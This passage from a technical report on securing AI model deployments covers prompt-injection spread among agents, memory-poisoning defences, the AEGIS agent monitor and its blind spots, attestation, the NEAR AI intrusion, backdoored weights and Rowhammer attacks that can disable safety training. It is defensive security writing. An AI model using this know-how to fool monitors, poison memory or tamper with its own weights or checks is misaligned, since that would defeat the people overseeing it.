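The researchers then divided AgentDojo's tools among groups of agents and ran 949 attacks per model in each of three arrangements. The last column shows their remedy, in which a coordinator must pass anything derived from a tool's output separately from its instructions. The receiving agent's planner never sees that material.

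| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With data kept separate between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The 12.9% includes all successful attacks, even those that needed only one agent. The 0.2%, about nine successes in 4,745 attempts, measures spread more directly, because in each success the injection passed from one agent to another as a trusted instruction. Low figures don't always indicate resistance. Flash Lite completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out many of the attacks, and Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

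Zero successes in 949 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, and these attacks came from a fixed set. An attacker who studies the defence and adapts might do better. The remedy lowered success on the maintenance tasks by 3.2 percentage points, on top of the reduction from CaMeL itself. The remedy works for agents arranged in a hierarchy, where each has one superior. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave open how to protect agents that share a memory or a message board, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did.

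During an incident, a defender also needs to know how many agents the injection reached, whether or not they acted on it. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) proposes measuring the share of other agents whose prompts included at least one poisoned memory. All of those agents should be quarantined until someone has examined them, since a poisoned memory may not take effect immediately.

### Keeping poisoned entries out of memory

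*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on 1,227 cases, using ten language models and three kinds of memory. Some attacks used a single harmful memory entry. Others spread the harm over several entries that each looked harmless, or used an entry that took effect only when a particular task came up. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent later behaved as the attacker wanted.

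| Defence | All attacks | Single entry | Combined entries | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Favouring reliable sources when searching memory | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Checking new entries for consistency | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Having a language model judge new entries | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Several defences together | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

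The combined defence barely affected ordinary work, with accuracy falling from 94.4% to 93.8%, but it let through about one attack in nine. Checks on new entries are inherently limited because a harmful instruction can look harmless when it is saved, such as one about month-end reports saved on the 10th. A filter strict enough to reject it would also reject many useful notes. Entries from tools or other agents corrupted behaviour more often than those from users, so they warrant stricter treatment.

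A system can check where a memory entry came from instead of judging its content. *SMSR* (2026) requires a cryptographic signature on each entry, which reduced the success rate of unsigned attacks from 93–100% to zero. Signatures didn't stop an attacker who could write signed entries, and a second defence only reduced that attacker's success rate to 37.8%. A hijacked agent may be this kind of attacker, because it is authorised to write to memory and its entries carry valid signatures.

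The system therefore has to record the text's source as well as the writer's identity, and keep that record when the text is summarised. Louck (2026) tested this with eight models in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*. Attacks that disguised an entry's origin, for example by having the agent summarise it, succeeded 68% of the time against a defence that scored content and 47% against one that tracked lineage. Louck's own system, which permanently ties an entry's authority to its origin, stopped all of these attacks and blocked no legitimate actions. This result is promising, but the system's designer ran the test.

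### AEGIS: watching what an agent does

Li and colleagues assume that some injections will succeed, so they designed AEGIS to stop the agent soon afterwards. They built it for scientific computing clusters, where agents work with their users' full permissions. An attacker can plant text in shared files or a compromised tool, then have the agent send data out inside its encrypted traffic to the company that hosts its language model.

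Each agent starts with a profile of what its task requires. The profile limits the files and tools the agent may use, the addresses it may contact, how much it may send, its running time and memory, and the flow of data between projects and agents. A user can write the profile, choose a template or have a language model draft it. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records the agent's system calls and sends a signed report every second to a central verifier. The verifier compares the reports with the profile and looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads.

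The response has four steps:

- For a minor violation, AEGIS throttles the agent's processor time and memory.
- For a moderate one, it revokes access to shared files.
- For a severe one, it suspends the job.
- For a critical one, it terminates the job and revokes its credentials.

Li and colleagues tried four attacks three times each on a single machine. AEGIS detected all twelve attempts, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds for each attack. In a separate test of six legitimate workflows, it raised no false alarms over 42 actions. The verifier used about 0.04% of processor time, but programs that only opened or read files took 24% to 28% longer when monitored.

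These results establish very little about how AEGIS would perform against an attacker who knows how it works. The researchers chose the four attacks themselves, and repeating an attack three times tests the software's consistency more than its coverage. Even if the four were a random sample of possible attacks, the true detection rate could be as low as 47%, because a system with that rate would still detect all four about 5% of the time (0.47^4). The 42 actions without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of 7%, which would be unworkable on a busy cluster.

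The half-second delay mostly reflects the design of the test. The attacks began midway through a one-second reporting period, so the next report came half a second later. With reports every ten seconds, the delay rose to five seconds. The measurement also excludes the time needed to suspend a job or revoke a credential after detection. Between 50 and 519 bytes had left before detection, which is a trivial part of a dataset but enough to contain a password.

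The order of AEGIS's four steps is questionable because it revokes an agent's credentials only at the last step, so stolen copies of them keep working after the agent is suspended. A defender could instead revoke the credentials at the same time as suspending the agent's job, which preserves its memory for investigators.

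## How can a running machine prove which software it is running?

An intruder who controls a machine's kernel can falsify the reports AEGIS relies on, just as they can defeat a hash check. A trustworthy proof must start from something the intruder can't rewrite, and must record each piece of software before it runs.

### Measuring each stage before it starts

A server starts in stages. Code built into the hardware starts the firmware, the firmware starts a bootloader, and the bootloader starts the kernel. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and records the hash before handing over control.

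The record goes into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a small set of registers. Software can't write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only extend them, an operation for which Haab (2025), in *Trusted Platform Module (TPM)*, gives this formula:

new = H(old || measurement)

*H* is a hash function, and || joins two values end to end.

Real hashes are too long to follow easily, so the example below uses three-digit numbers and a toy hash function. The function writes the old value and the new measurement side by side as one number, divides it by 997 and keeps the remainder. If the register holds 412 and the next measurement is 735, dividing 412,735 by 997 leaves 974, which becomes the register's new value. The table compares a normal start with one after an intruder has changed a single byte of the bootloader, which gives the bootloader an unrelated hash.

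| Software about to start | Normal measurement | Register afterwards | Measurement after tampering | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Machine switched on) | – | 000 | – | 000 |
| Bootloader | 412 | 412 | 087 | 087 |
| Kernel | 735 | 974 | 735 | 996 |
| Inference server | 268 | 199 | 268 | 265 |

The kernel and the inference server are the same in both cases, but the final values differ because each step builds on the one before. The altered bootloader could record false measurements for everything that starts after it. It can't remove its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before the bootloader ran.

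To hide the change, the intruder would need to add another entry that turns 265 back into 199. With the toy function, anyone can work backwards to find that the entry 401 does this. TPMs commonly use the hash function SHA-256, for which nobody knows a better method than guessing. Finding the right entry would take around 2^256 guesses, a 78-digit number. This is why Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, stress that the extend operation is one-way.

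The register also depends on the order of the entries and can absorb any number of them. *Platform Configuration Register (PCR)* explains that if the chip instead had to discard old results to make room, an intruder could replace genuine measurements with bogus ones.

The final value doesn't show which entry was wrong, so the machine also keeps an event log of every measurement. A checker recomputes the chain from the log and compares the result with the register. If they match, nobody has altered the log, even if the intruder controlled the disk it was on. Real logs are much longer than three entries. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* shows one with 136 measurements across several registers.

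The chip normally clears its boot registers only when the machine restarts. ZEDEDA's *TPM PCR Index Security Implications* lists an exception, register 16, which software can reset at any time because it is meant for debugging. An intruder could therefore erase the record in register 16, which makes it unreliable for verifying the machine's software.

Nothing measures the first code in the chain. That code and the TPM are the root of trust, the parts that everyone has to assume are correct and that the other checks start from. The firmware just above them is also a weak point. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), a flaw disclosed in October 2026 affects EDK II, the open-source code on which nearly every firmware vendor builds. While a machine is starting over the network, as many data-centre machines do, an attacker who can send it a packet and knows its exact firmware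 build can run code at the highest privilege level before Secure Boot, the feature that refuses to start unsigned software, has any effect. The firmware's recorded hash would still be correct, since the stored firmware hasn't changed. The attacker's code could then record the expected hash of a clean kernel and start a different one.

### Sending the proof to someone else

A defender shouldn't rely on a suspect machine to judge its own registers, so in remote attestation another machine judges them. The general design is described in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The document calls the machine being examined the attester, the machine that examines the evidence the verifier, and whoever acts on the result the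 relying party.

Suppose an inference server needs the key to encrypted model weights. The server is the attester, and the service that holds the key is the relying party.

1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The server's TPM signs its register values together with the nonce, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The server returns the signed report and its event log.
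4. The verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, which RFC 9334 calls an endorsement.
5. It checks the nonce, recomputes the chain from the log and compares each measurement with a reference value, the hash it expects for approved software.
6. It sends a signed result to the key service, which applies its own rules and either releases the key or refuses.

Without the nonce, an intruder could save a report from before the intrusion and send it again afterwards. The nonce proves only that the chip signed the report recently. The measurements in the report may date from a start-up weeks earlier. Birkholz and colleagues also note that the machine's state can change immediately after it produces the report.

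The reference values take the most work to maintain because every software update changes a hash. Like the recorded digests at Hugging Face, they must also be out of the intruder's reach, so the verifier should run outside the cluster it checks and be managed by different administrators.

Outsiders may not be able to confirm the reference values for themselves. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises a report on a pilot that ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model in an attested environment. Google publishes reference values for the pilot's operating system, but nobody else can rebuild it and get the same hash, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation report. Some of the model's software was proprietary, so the reviewers couldn't inspect all the code.

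This arrangement can still help Google notice an outside intruder, but it gives much weaker assurance to someone who doubts Google. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI models in use and found none adequate against a deployer with a state's capabilities.

### Withholding the key

A failed check does not by itself stop an altered server. MITRE's *TPM Boot Integrity* points out that the TPM only provides the register values and takes no action on them. If the result goes to a dashboard nobody is watching, the server keeps answering users.

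An operator can use encryption to prevent a server that fails attestation from running the model. The operator stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key in a separate service, which releases it only after a successful attestation. A server with an altered kernel can still start, but it cannot decrypt the weights. RFC 9334 gives this use as an example, for manufacturers who want to keep customers from seeing the models on their devices.

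The weights key must reach only the machine that passed the check. Otherwise, an intruder could forward a clean server's report and collect the key on another machine. To prevent this, the server creates a new key pair inside its protected memory and includes the public key in the signed report. The key service encrypts the weights key with that public key, so only the server that produced the report can decrypt it.

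A TPM can also enforce a simpler rule without a remote verifier. Arthur and Challener explain that the chip can allow a stored key to be used only when its registers hold particular values. This works when the network is down, but the operator has to update the rule on every machine whenever the approved software changes.

Withholding keys can cause outages. If an engineer installs a new kernel on 100 servers and forgets to register its hash, none of them can load the model after restarting. The same happens if the verifier is unreachable. Operators can reduce the risk by running several verifiers and updating a few servers first. They shouldn't let servers skip the check when the verifier fails, because an intruder could then bypass attestation by disabling the verifier.

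The service can't take back a key after releasing it. The server holds the key in memory, so a later refusal affects only the server's next start. For access to databases and other services, the operator can issue credentials that last ten minutes and renew them only after another successful attestation. A server that starts failing attestation then loses access within ten minutes. RFC 9334 also describes a hardware watchdog that forces a machine to restart unless it regularly receives a fresh, satisfactory attestation result. This is useful against malicious software that may block restarts to avoid an update that would remove it.

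### Protecting the software from its host

Measured boot records which hypervisor and operating system a machine has loaded, but both can still read everything that runs above them. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area designed to stop the machine's operator and operating system from reading or altering its contents. On current servers it is usually a confidential virtual machine, built with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, blocks the hypervisor's access and signs a report of what it loaded at the start.

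That covers the processor, but most of a language model's computation runs on the accelerator. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how NVIDIA extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The GPU has a root of trust on the chip and checks and measures its own firmware as it starts. The driver, running inside the confidential virtual machine, opens an encrypted session with the GPU and obtains a signed report. Users can wait until the report passes a check before sending any data.

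The GPU can't directly read the virtual machine's encrypted memory. In NVIDIA's documented design for Hopper chips, software places encrypted data in a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the other side collects and decrypts it. The hypervisor can read the buffer but can't decrypt the data in it.

Intel's design uses two verifiers for a server with both kinds of protection. Intel's service checks the confidential virtual machine, and NVIDIA's checks the GPU against reference values that NVIDIA publishes. The client has to confirm that both reports come from the same system, since a genuine GPU report could otherwise come from a different machine.

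| Source of the report | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| TPM | Firmware, bootloader, kernel and selected settings | Later changes in memory |
| Processor with a confidential virtual machine | The virtual machine's initial contents, plus anything its software records later | The host's software, and later changes in the virtual machine's memory |
| NVIDIA GPU | The GPU's firmware and hardware settings | The driver in the kernel, the inference server and the model |
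| Network card or accelerator switch | The device's own firmware | The machines that send data through it |

A client who checks only the GPU report has not checked the GPU's driver, which is part of the virtual machine. The report is easy to misread on this point because NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a field for the driver's version and another for "driver" reference measurements. According to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, those measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU.

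A large model requires more checks. If its weights are spread over sixteen GPUs in two machines, the client needs sixteen GPU reports and two processor reports. The links between them matter too, and NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes separate attestation for its network cards and for the switches that connect accelerators. One unchecked device on the path may expose data that the others protect, unless the data is encrypted while passing through it.

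Few published figures show how much extra computing is needed for model inference. The pilot report that MINT Research summarises puts it at under 5%, a figure taken from NVIDIA's measurements of its own H100 chip. Newer chips or different workloads may give other results. The pilot's main expense was staff time for legal agreements and code review.

The bounce buffer should add little overhead to ordinary chat, because a typical prompt is a few kilobytes of text and the weights, at 50 gigabytes per accelerator in the earlier example, cross the buffer only when the server starts. Overhead should be higher on a server that keeps moving data between main memory and the GPU. Even 5% overhead affects containment. It would raise the load on 100 replicas from 70% to about 74%, and the number an operator could quarantine while keeping the others below 85% would fall from 17 to 13.

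### Changes after the software has loaded

Boot measurements and TEE reports describe software as it was when it loaded, so they are evidence of load-time integrity. Run-time integrity means the program in memory still contains the intended code and does only what that code should do. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a running program can break run-time integrity without changing any file or measurement.

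Linux can extend measurement past start-up by hashing each program file before running it and adding the hash to a TPM register. This catches a new malicious program on disk or an altered copy of the inference server, but it misses code that exists only in memory. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) describes Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that attackers were exploiting by the spring of 2026. The attack left no trace on disk and let a program escape from any container in a Kubernetes cluster. File measurement can also miss code written in interpreted languages such as Python, which much AI software uses. The system hashes the Python interpreter, but it doesn't hash instructions sent straight to the interpreter over the network, because they aren't in a file.

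A kernel monitor reads memory directly and repeatedly hashes the kernel's code and the tables that determine which code handles each system call, since these should rarely change. But other parts of the kernel, such as the list of running programs, change all the time, and an intruder can hide a program by removing it from that list. Like AEGIS's monitor, a kernel monitor is also only as safe as the kernel it runs in.

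Kernel attacks have become cheap to find. The 6 November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that OpenAI pointed an automated system at the Linux kernel in mid-October. The system found 2,300 possible flaws, reproduced 1,700 and produced 948 working attacks that give an ordinary account administrator rights. The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,279 per attack. The hacking contest Pwn2Own has historically paid $20,000 for one. The attacks worked on a standard desktop version of Linux and required existing access to the machine, so the count doesn't apply directly to a hardened server. But an operator can't rely on a container to keep an intruder away from the kernel, and therefore from the monitor.

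Control-flow checks monitor how a program moves from one piece of code to the next. Many attacks make a program jump to a place its developers never intended. To prevent this, the processor or the operating system can keep a protected record of where each function should return and stop the program if it goes elsewhere. These checks miss attacks that follow permitted paths, for example by changing a stored value that determines whether a user is an administrator. They also miss attacks that abuse a feature designed to run code.

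Inspection from outside the operating system is harder for an intruder to disable. A hypervisor can read a virtual machine's memory without relying on the operating system inside it, so it may find a program that the kernel's own list omits. But it gets only raw memory, and interpreting that requires knowing how that version of the kernel arranges its data. A separate processor, for instance on a network card with access to main memory, can also inspect memory, even if the hypervisor is compromised. It can't read values held inside the main processor, and it may miss a change that appears and disappears between two readings. Neither method normally covers the accelerator's memory.

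Confidential virtual machines prevent most of this outside inspection because they encrypt memory to keep the hypervisor and other devices from reading it. The encryption also stops a defender from taking an ordinary memory copy during quarantine. An operator who chooses a trusted execution environment therefore has to put monitoring and evidence-collection tools inside it before an intrusion. Those tools add to the trusted computing base, and the same intruder may compromise them.

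### The intrusion at NEAR AI

In November 2026 an intruder got inside such an environment at NEAR AI, a company that sells access to AI models and promises that even it can't read customers' requests. NEAR AI says the user's device encrypts each prompt, and a confidential virtual machine decrypts and processes it. It says users can also request a signed report to check the environment. The company had also added Intel's verification service, because customers otherwise had to accept a check in which "the operator attests, the operator verifies".

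NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (9 November 2026) says the intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source inference server, and ran code on one of NEAR AI's servers. Because SGLang ran inside the trusted execution environment, the intruder could have observed requests being processed there on 8 November, including those sent in confidential mode. NEAR AI doesn't claim that the intruder read them and doesn't say how many requests passed through the server that day.

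Andrew Miller, who has reviewed private AI services as a volunteer, gives a more specific account. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, dates the attack to between 6 and 8 November and traces it to three weaknesses:

- SGLang has an administrative function for updating model weights that can turn incoming data into running code.
- An administrator password should protect that function, but NEAR AI's configuration never set one.
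- NEAR AI's own proxy, the program that passes requests to SGLang, had a flaw that let an outside request reach the administrative functions.

The company's report mentions only SGLang. Miller's account is better evidence on the cause because it links to NEAR AI's public configuration files and code. It also gives other operators a broader lesson than updating SGLang, which would close one weakness. A password or a sound proxy might have blocked the attack even with the flaw still present.

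From the inference server the intruder moved into the rest of the company's infrastructure. NEAR AI doesn't explain which connection or credential made that possible. It confirms the following losses:

| What the intruder reached | Information exposed |
|---|---|
| An internal system behind Private Chat, a discontinued product | Names and email addresses of about 100 users, with plan and balance details for some |
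| 18 AI agents on an older system outside the trusted execution environment | Chat history, settings and logs |
| Logs | API keys of two cloud customers |

The company found no sign that the intruder had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files. The trusted execution environment protects its contents from the host, but it was never meant to stop the intruder from moving to other systems. Separate network rules have to restrict what a program inside the environment may contact. Two of the systems the intruder reached, one discontinued and one on older infrastructure, still held customer data.

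When NEAR AI detected the intrusion, it cancelled all active sessions and administrator credentials, replaced every agent token, took Private Chat offline and installed a fix on all inference servers. It then replaced its remaining credentials and completed a forensic review. The news site The Block reports that the company also paused its cloud service during the investigation. The response was broad for code running on one server, but reasonable because the intruder had already moved beyond that server.

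The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) lists questions NEAR AI had not answered by 10 November. The company had not said which versions of SGLang were affected or whether the project had released a fix, so other operators couldn't tell whether they were exposed. It had notified people whose account details or agents the intruder accessed, but had not said whether it had contacted those whose confidential requests passed through the compromised server. It also had not said whether that server handled any chats from Brave, a browser maker that uses NEAR AI's protected servers for some chats with its assistant.

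A user who checked the server's attestation during the intrusion would probably have received a valid report. The intruder ran code inside an approved program, and none of the accounts describes a change to the measured files. The missing password would not have caused the check to fail either, because the configuration that NEAR AI had published also lacked one. The company concedes that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment".

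Attestation did help outsiders look for flaws in the software actually in use, because NEAR AI publishes its code and configuration and the attestation reports tie them to the running servers. teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software images since July. In August it noted that SGLang's administrative functions required no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them from outside requests. As teemoon says in Miller's account, its audits missed both steps of the exploit chain, which were the flaw in the proxy and the function that could run code.

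That nearly succeeded, but these reviews were voluntary. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software these services share, and of no private inference provider that pays outsiders to report flaws in it. An attacker can read the same public code and has a stronger incentive to complete an attack.

Miller also describes two failures outside the protected software. At Phala, a competitor of NEAR AI, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the trusted execution environment, and the attacker got in with the help of a monitoring dashboard outside it. Venice, which resells both companies' services, rewrites an unencrypted part of each request that specifies which key will encrypt the answer. Someone who controlled Venice's servers could substitute their own key and read the answers, and the machine running the model would still pass every check.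 Four volunteer reviews, one of them Miller's, had missed this. A client should therefore refuse reports from machines in developer mode and confirm that the key for the answer is its own.

### Using the result during an intrusion

A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip signed a fresh report and that the software it measured matched the approved versions when it loaded. This assumes that the chip's root of trust and signing key are sound, which physical attacks can undermine. The report doesn't show that the approved software has no flaws or that nobody has exploited it since it loaded. It also doesn't show that the model weights are the right ones, unless the system measured them too.

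A failed check is therefore much more informative than a successful one. Suppose that 10% of the servers that raise a certain alert are compromised, that 30% of those intrusions alter something attestation measures, and that 1% of healthy servers fail the check because of a forgotten update. A failed check then raises the chance that a server is compromised from 10% to 77%, while a pass lowers it only to 7.3%. These percentages are invented, but a pass will be weak evidence whenever most intruders work in memory, so it shouldn't cancel a quarantine.

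Attestation is more helpful for finding machines that need repair. In the autumn of 2026, a flaw in the Linux kernel gave attackers a possible way to take over certain servers remotely without logging in. Hackaday reports that the kernel's developers fixed it in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their versions as vulnerable on 31 October. An operator can use signed reports to check which kernel each server loaded, which is more dependable than relying on an inventory program that an intruder may have altered.

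The operator also has to remove vulnerable versions from the reference values. Restarting a server removes an intruder whose code exists only in its memory, and the new attestation will be valid. But if the vulnerable version is still among the reference values, the server can pass the check, receive the key to the weights and be open to the same attack minutes later.

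## How can defenders check that the model itself has not been altered?

Remote attestation covers a model's weights only if the server measures them while loading. An intruder could change the stored files before loading, or the copy in the accelerators' memory afterwards. They could also leave the weights alone and edit the small files that control how the model behaves.

### Weights in storage

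A single hash is awkward for a file of several hundred gigabytes. A mismatch tells the operator that something has changed but not where, and sixteen accelerators that each load a sixteenth of the weights can't check their own shares. A hash tree solves both problems. The operator cuts the file into blocks, hashes each one, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. For four blocks with hashes *h1* to *h4*:

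root = H(H(h1 || h2) || H(h3 || h4))

A machine that has only the third block can still check it. It hashes the block, combines the result with *h4* and then with the hash of the first pair, and compares the outcome with the root. The number of extra hashes grows slowly with the size of the file. If a one-terabyte file is split into a million one-megabyte blocks, a machine needs 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes, to check a block.

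The operator then signs the root or a list of the hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a specification for this called OpenSSF Model Signing. *BadEngram* (2026), a study of backdoors in the memory components of language models, includes a similar checker. The model's producer signs a manifest that names the approved version and gives the hash of every file. Before the model is loaded, the checker verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes, and rejects the model if a file is missing, altered or extra. On a full production model, the checker accepted the original and identified exactly the six groups of weights that the researchers' attack had changed.

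Naming the version in the manifest matters because an old model with a known weakness still has a valid signature. A checker that verifies only the signature would let an intruder replace the current model with the old one.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that an ordinary processor can take several minutes to check 100 gigabytes by hashing them. They propose hashing on the GPU instead and claim this takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That would be more than a terabyte per second, about as fast as they say a GPU can read its memory, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

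Spoczynski and Melara's better argument for using the GPU is that hashing the weights after they reach the accelerator closes the gap between checking and use, provided an intruder can't tamper with the hashing. Normally the processor checks the file and then copies it to the accelerator, and an intruder may be able to change the data in between. The flaws in NVIDIA's container toolkit came from the same kind of gap. To protect the hashing, the design depends on a hardware link between confidential virtual machines and accelerators, which Spoczynski and Melara describe as a future capability.

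### What a valid signature can hide

A signature shows which key signed the weights, not how the model behaves. *BadEngram* states that its checker can't detect weights that were malicious before the producer signed them, a compromise of the signing system or the build pipeline, or changes made in memory after the check.

Suppose an intruder gets into a training cluster on 1 March and adds poisoned examples to the training data on 3 March. Training finishes on 20 March, and the release team signs the weights the next day. Every server then loads a backdoored model, and every check passes. Nobody misused the signing key, and the release team followed its procedure.

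Hashes from earlier stages can help here. If the team also recorded the dataset's hash on 1 March, it can see that the data changed after that date. Keeping such records for AI models is a lot of work because, as Spoczynski and Melara point out, each round of further training or compression produces new weights that need a new hash and signature.

If the intruder has the signing key, the operator can't tell genuine releases from forged ones by their signatures. A key for signing models should never be on the serving cluster, which needs only the public key. Compromised programs there could read the signing key, as they could read Hugging Face's key for identity tokens. Operators can also keep a separate list of every release they meant to sign, so that a valid signature on an unlisted model raises an alarm.

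### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker who can't write to the model's weights may still be able to damage them. Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading one row over and over can drain charge from the rows next to it and flip bits there. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets one program change another program's memory.

The damage depends on which bit flips. In the common 16-bit format, a weight has one bit for its sign, five for its exponent (which sets its scale) and ten for its digits. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Flipping the lowest digit bit changes 0.01 by less than 0.1%.

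Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Their method calculates which bit would increase the model's errors most, flips it, and repeats. The weights were stored as 8-bit whole numbers, which are harder to damage because no single flip can make a weight enormous. They simulated the flips in software, and the attacker has to know the weights.

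*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports real bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory, with error correction switched off. The researchers found eight flips and tested four of them on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the four hit the highest exponent bit, and either one alone could cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.3% to below 0.1%. The other two hit mantissa bits and changed accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points.

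A second attack from the same group, which Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, describe, causes thousands of times more flips:

| | GPUHammer (2025) | GPUThor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA cards with flips | A6000 | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 |
| Flips per gigabyte, error correction off | 16 | About 73,000 to 378,000 |
| Cards without flips | A100, RTX 3080 | All tested cards with HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 memory |
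| Error correction on | Not tested | 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent error on an A6000 |

Most of NVIDIA's data-centre accelerators, including the A100 and H100, use HBM. The absence of bit flips in HBM is reassuring but doesn't prove these chips are immune, since a stronger attack succeeded on the A6000 within about a year of the first.

### What error-correcting memory still protects

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware check whether other bits have flipped. GPUThor inferred that the A6000 keeps one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. This is enough to repair one flipped bit and to detect two. Three flips can look like one, in which case the hardware wrongly flips a fourth bit and reports the error as corrected. GPUHammer found in tests that error correction slows machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%.

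In 2025, error correction was an adequate defence against Rowhammer, and NVIDIA recommended it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* dates the company's new notice to 21 August 2026. With error correction on, GPUThor crashed the A6000 about once an hour. It could also give an ordinary program administrator rights on the host machine by altering the tables that record which memory each program may use. An attacker with those rights can change the model's weights directly. Even errors that the hardware detects are dangerous, because programs can keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the GPU stops them.

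NVIDIA currently advises operators to keep error correction on but not rely on it alone, according to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions. NVIDIA also advises them to restrict which parts of the host's memory the GPU can reach, using a hardware unit called the IOMMU, and to use data-centre products where they need more assurance. The memory restriction blocks or greatly limits the route from a detected error to the host, but it did not stop the exploit that used the single silent error.

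NVIDIA also recommends watching for memory errors, unexpected GPU resets and replaced memory rows. This has a good chance of catching a careless attacker, since the GPUThor campaign produced 94 detected errors for each silent one. A patient attacker is harder to catch. The researchers could locate usable weak spots in about four days without triggering the errors that cause a crash. That search still causes corrected errors, but the card's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, so an operator should set the alert on a sudden rise rather than a high total.

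All of this requires the attacker to run programs on the same GPU. If an operator's GPUs run only its own inference server, the main threat is an intruder who already controls a program on them. A company that rents out shared workstation cards could be attacked by any of its customers. GPUHammer's method of damaging another customer's model doesn't work when each customer has a separate hardware partition or a whole GPU.

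Some bit-flip attacks are meant to leave the model working, which makes them harder to notice than attacks that wreck it. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) cites PrisonBreak, a 2025 attack that used Rowhammer on GPU memory to disable a language model's safety training. The paper also simulates bit flips in the KV cache, where an inference server stores intermediate results to reuse across requests that begin with the same text. A flip there can silently change the answers to all of those requests, and a hash of the weights would still match. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes an attack on availability instead. It tries to trap the model in endless output by targeting the part of some language models that chooses which sections of the network handle each piece of text.

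### The cost of checking memory

Hashing the weights again while the model is running would reveal a flipped bit, but it requires reading all of them, which takes 200 seconds for one terabyte at 5 gigabytes per second. The operator also can't always compare the result with the hash of the stored file, because many servers rearrange or compress the weights while loading them. In that case, the operator has to compute the reference hashes from the weights in memory, immediately after a load they trust.

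Checking a random sample is faster. If the terabyte consists of a million blocks, reading 10,000 of them takes two seconds. But the sample includes any particular block only 1% of the time. If *k* blocks have changed, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − 0.99^*k*:

| Altered blocks | Chance that one sample finds any |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Sampling therefore detects some alterations much more reliably than others. Further training or swapping in a different model usually changes weights throughout the model, so checking the first few sampled blocks would reveal either one. A bit flip changes only one block, so the sample will almost certainly miss it.

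Repeated sampling finds a single altered block sooner if the operator works through all the blocks in a shuffled order, which takes about 50 samples on average and 100 at most. Drawing a completely new sample each time takes 100 on average and can take several hundred. If the operator takes one two-second sample every 200 seconds, so that checking occupies the memory 1% of the time, a full pass takes about five and a half hours. The order should change with every pass, because an intruder who learns it can restore an altered block just before it is checked.

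### Checksums that run alongside the model

The accelerator has to read the weights to compute an answer, so several research teams have built the check into that step. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, designed such a check against the Bit-Flip Attack. In their tests, the attack targeted the highest bit of an 8-bit weight at least 91% of the time, and flipping that bit changes the weight by 128.

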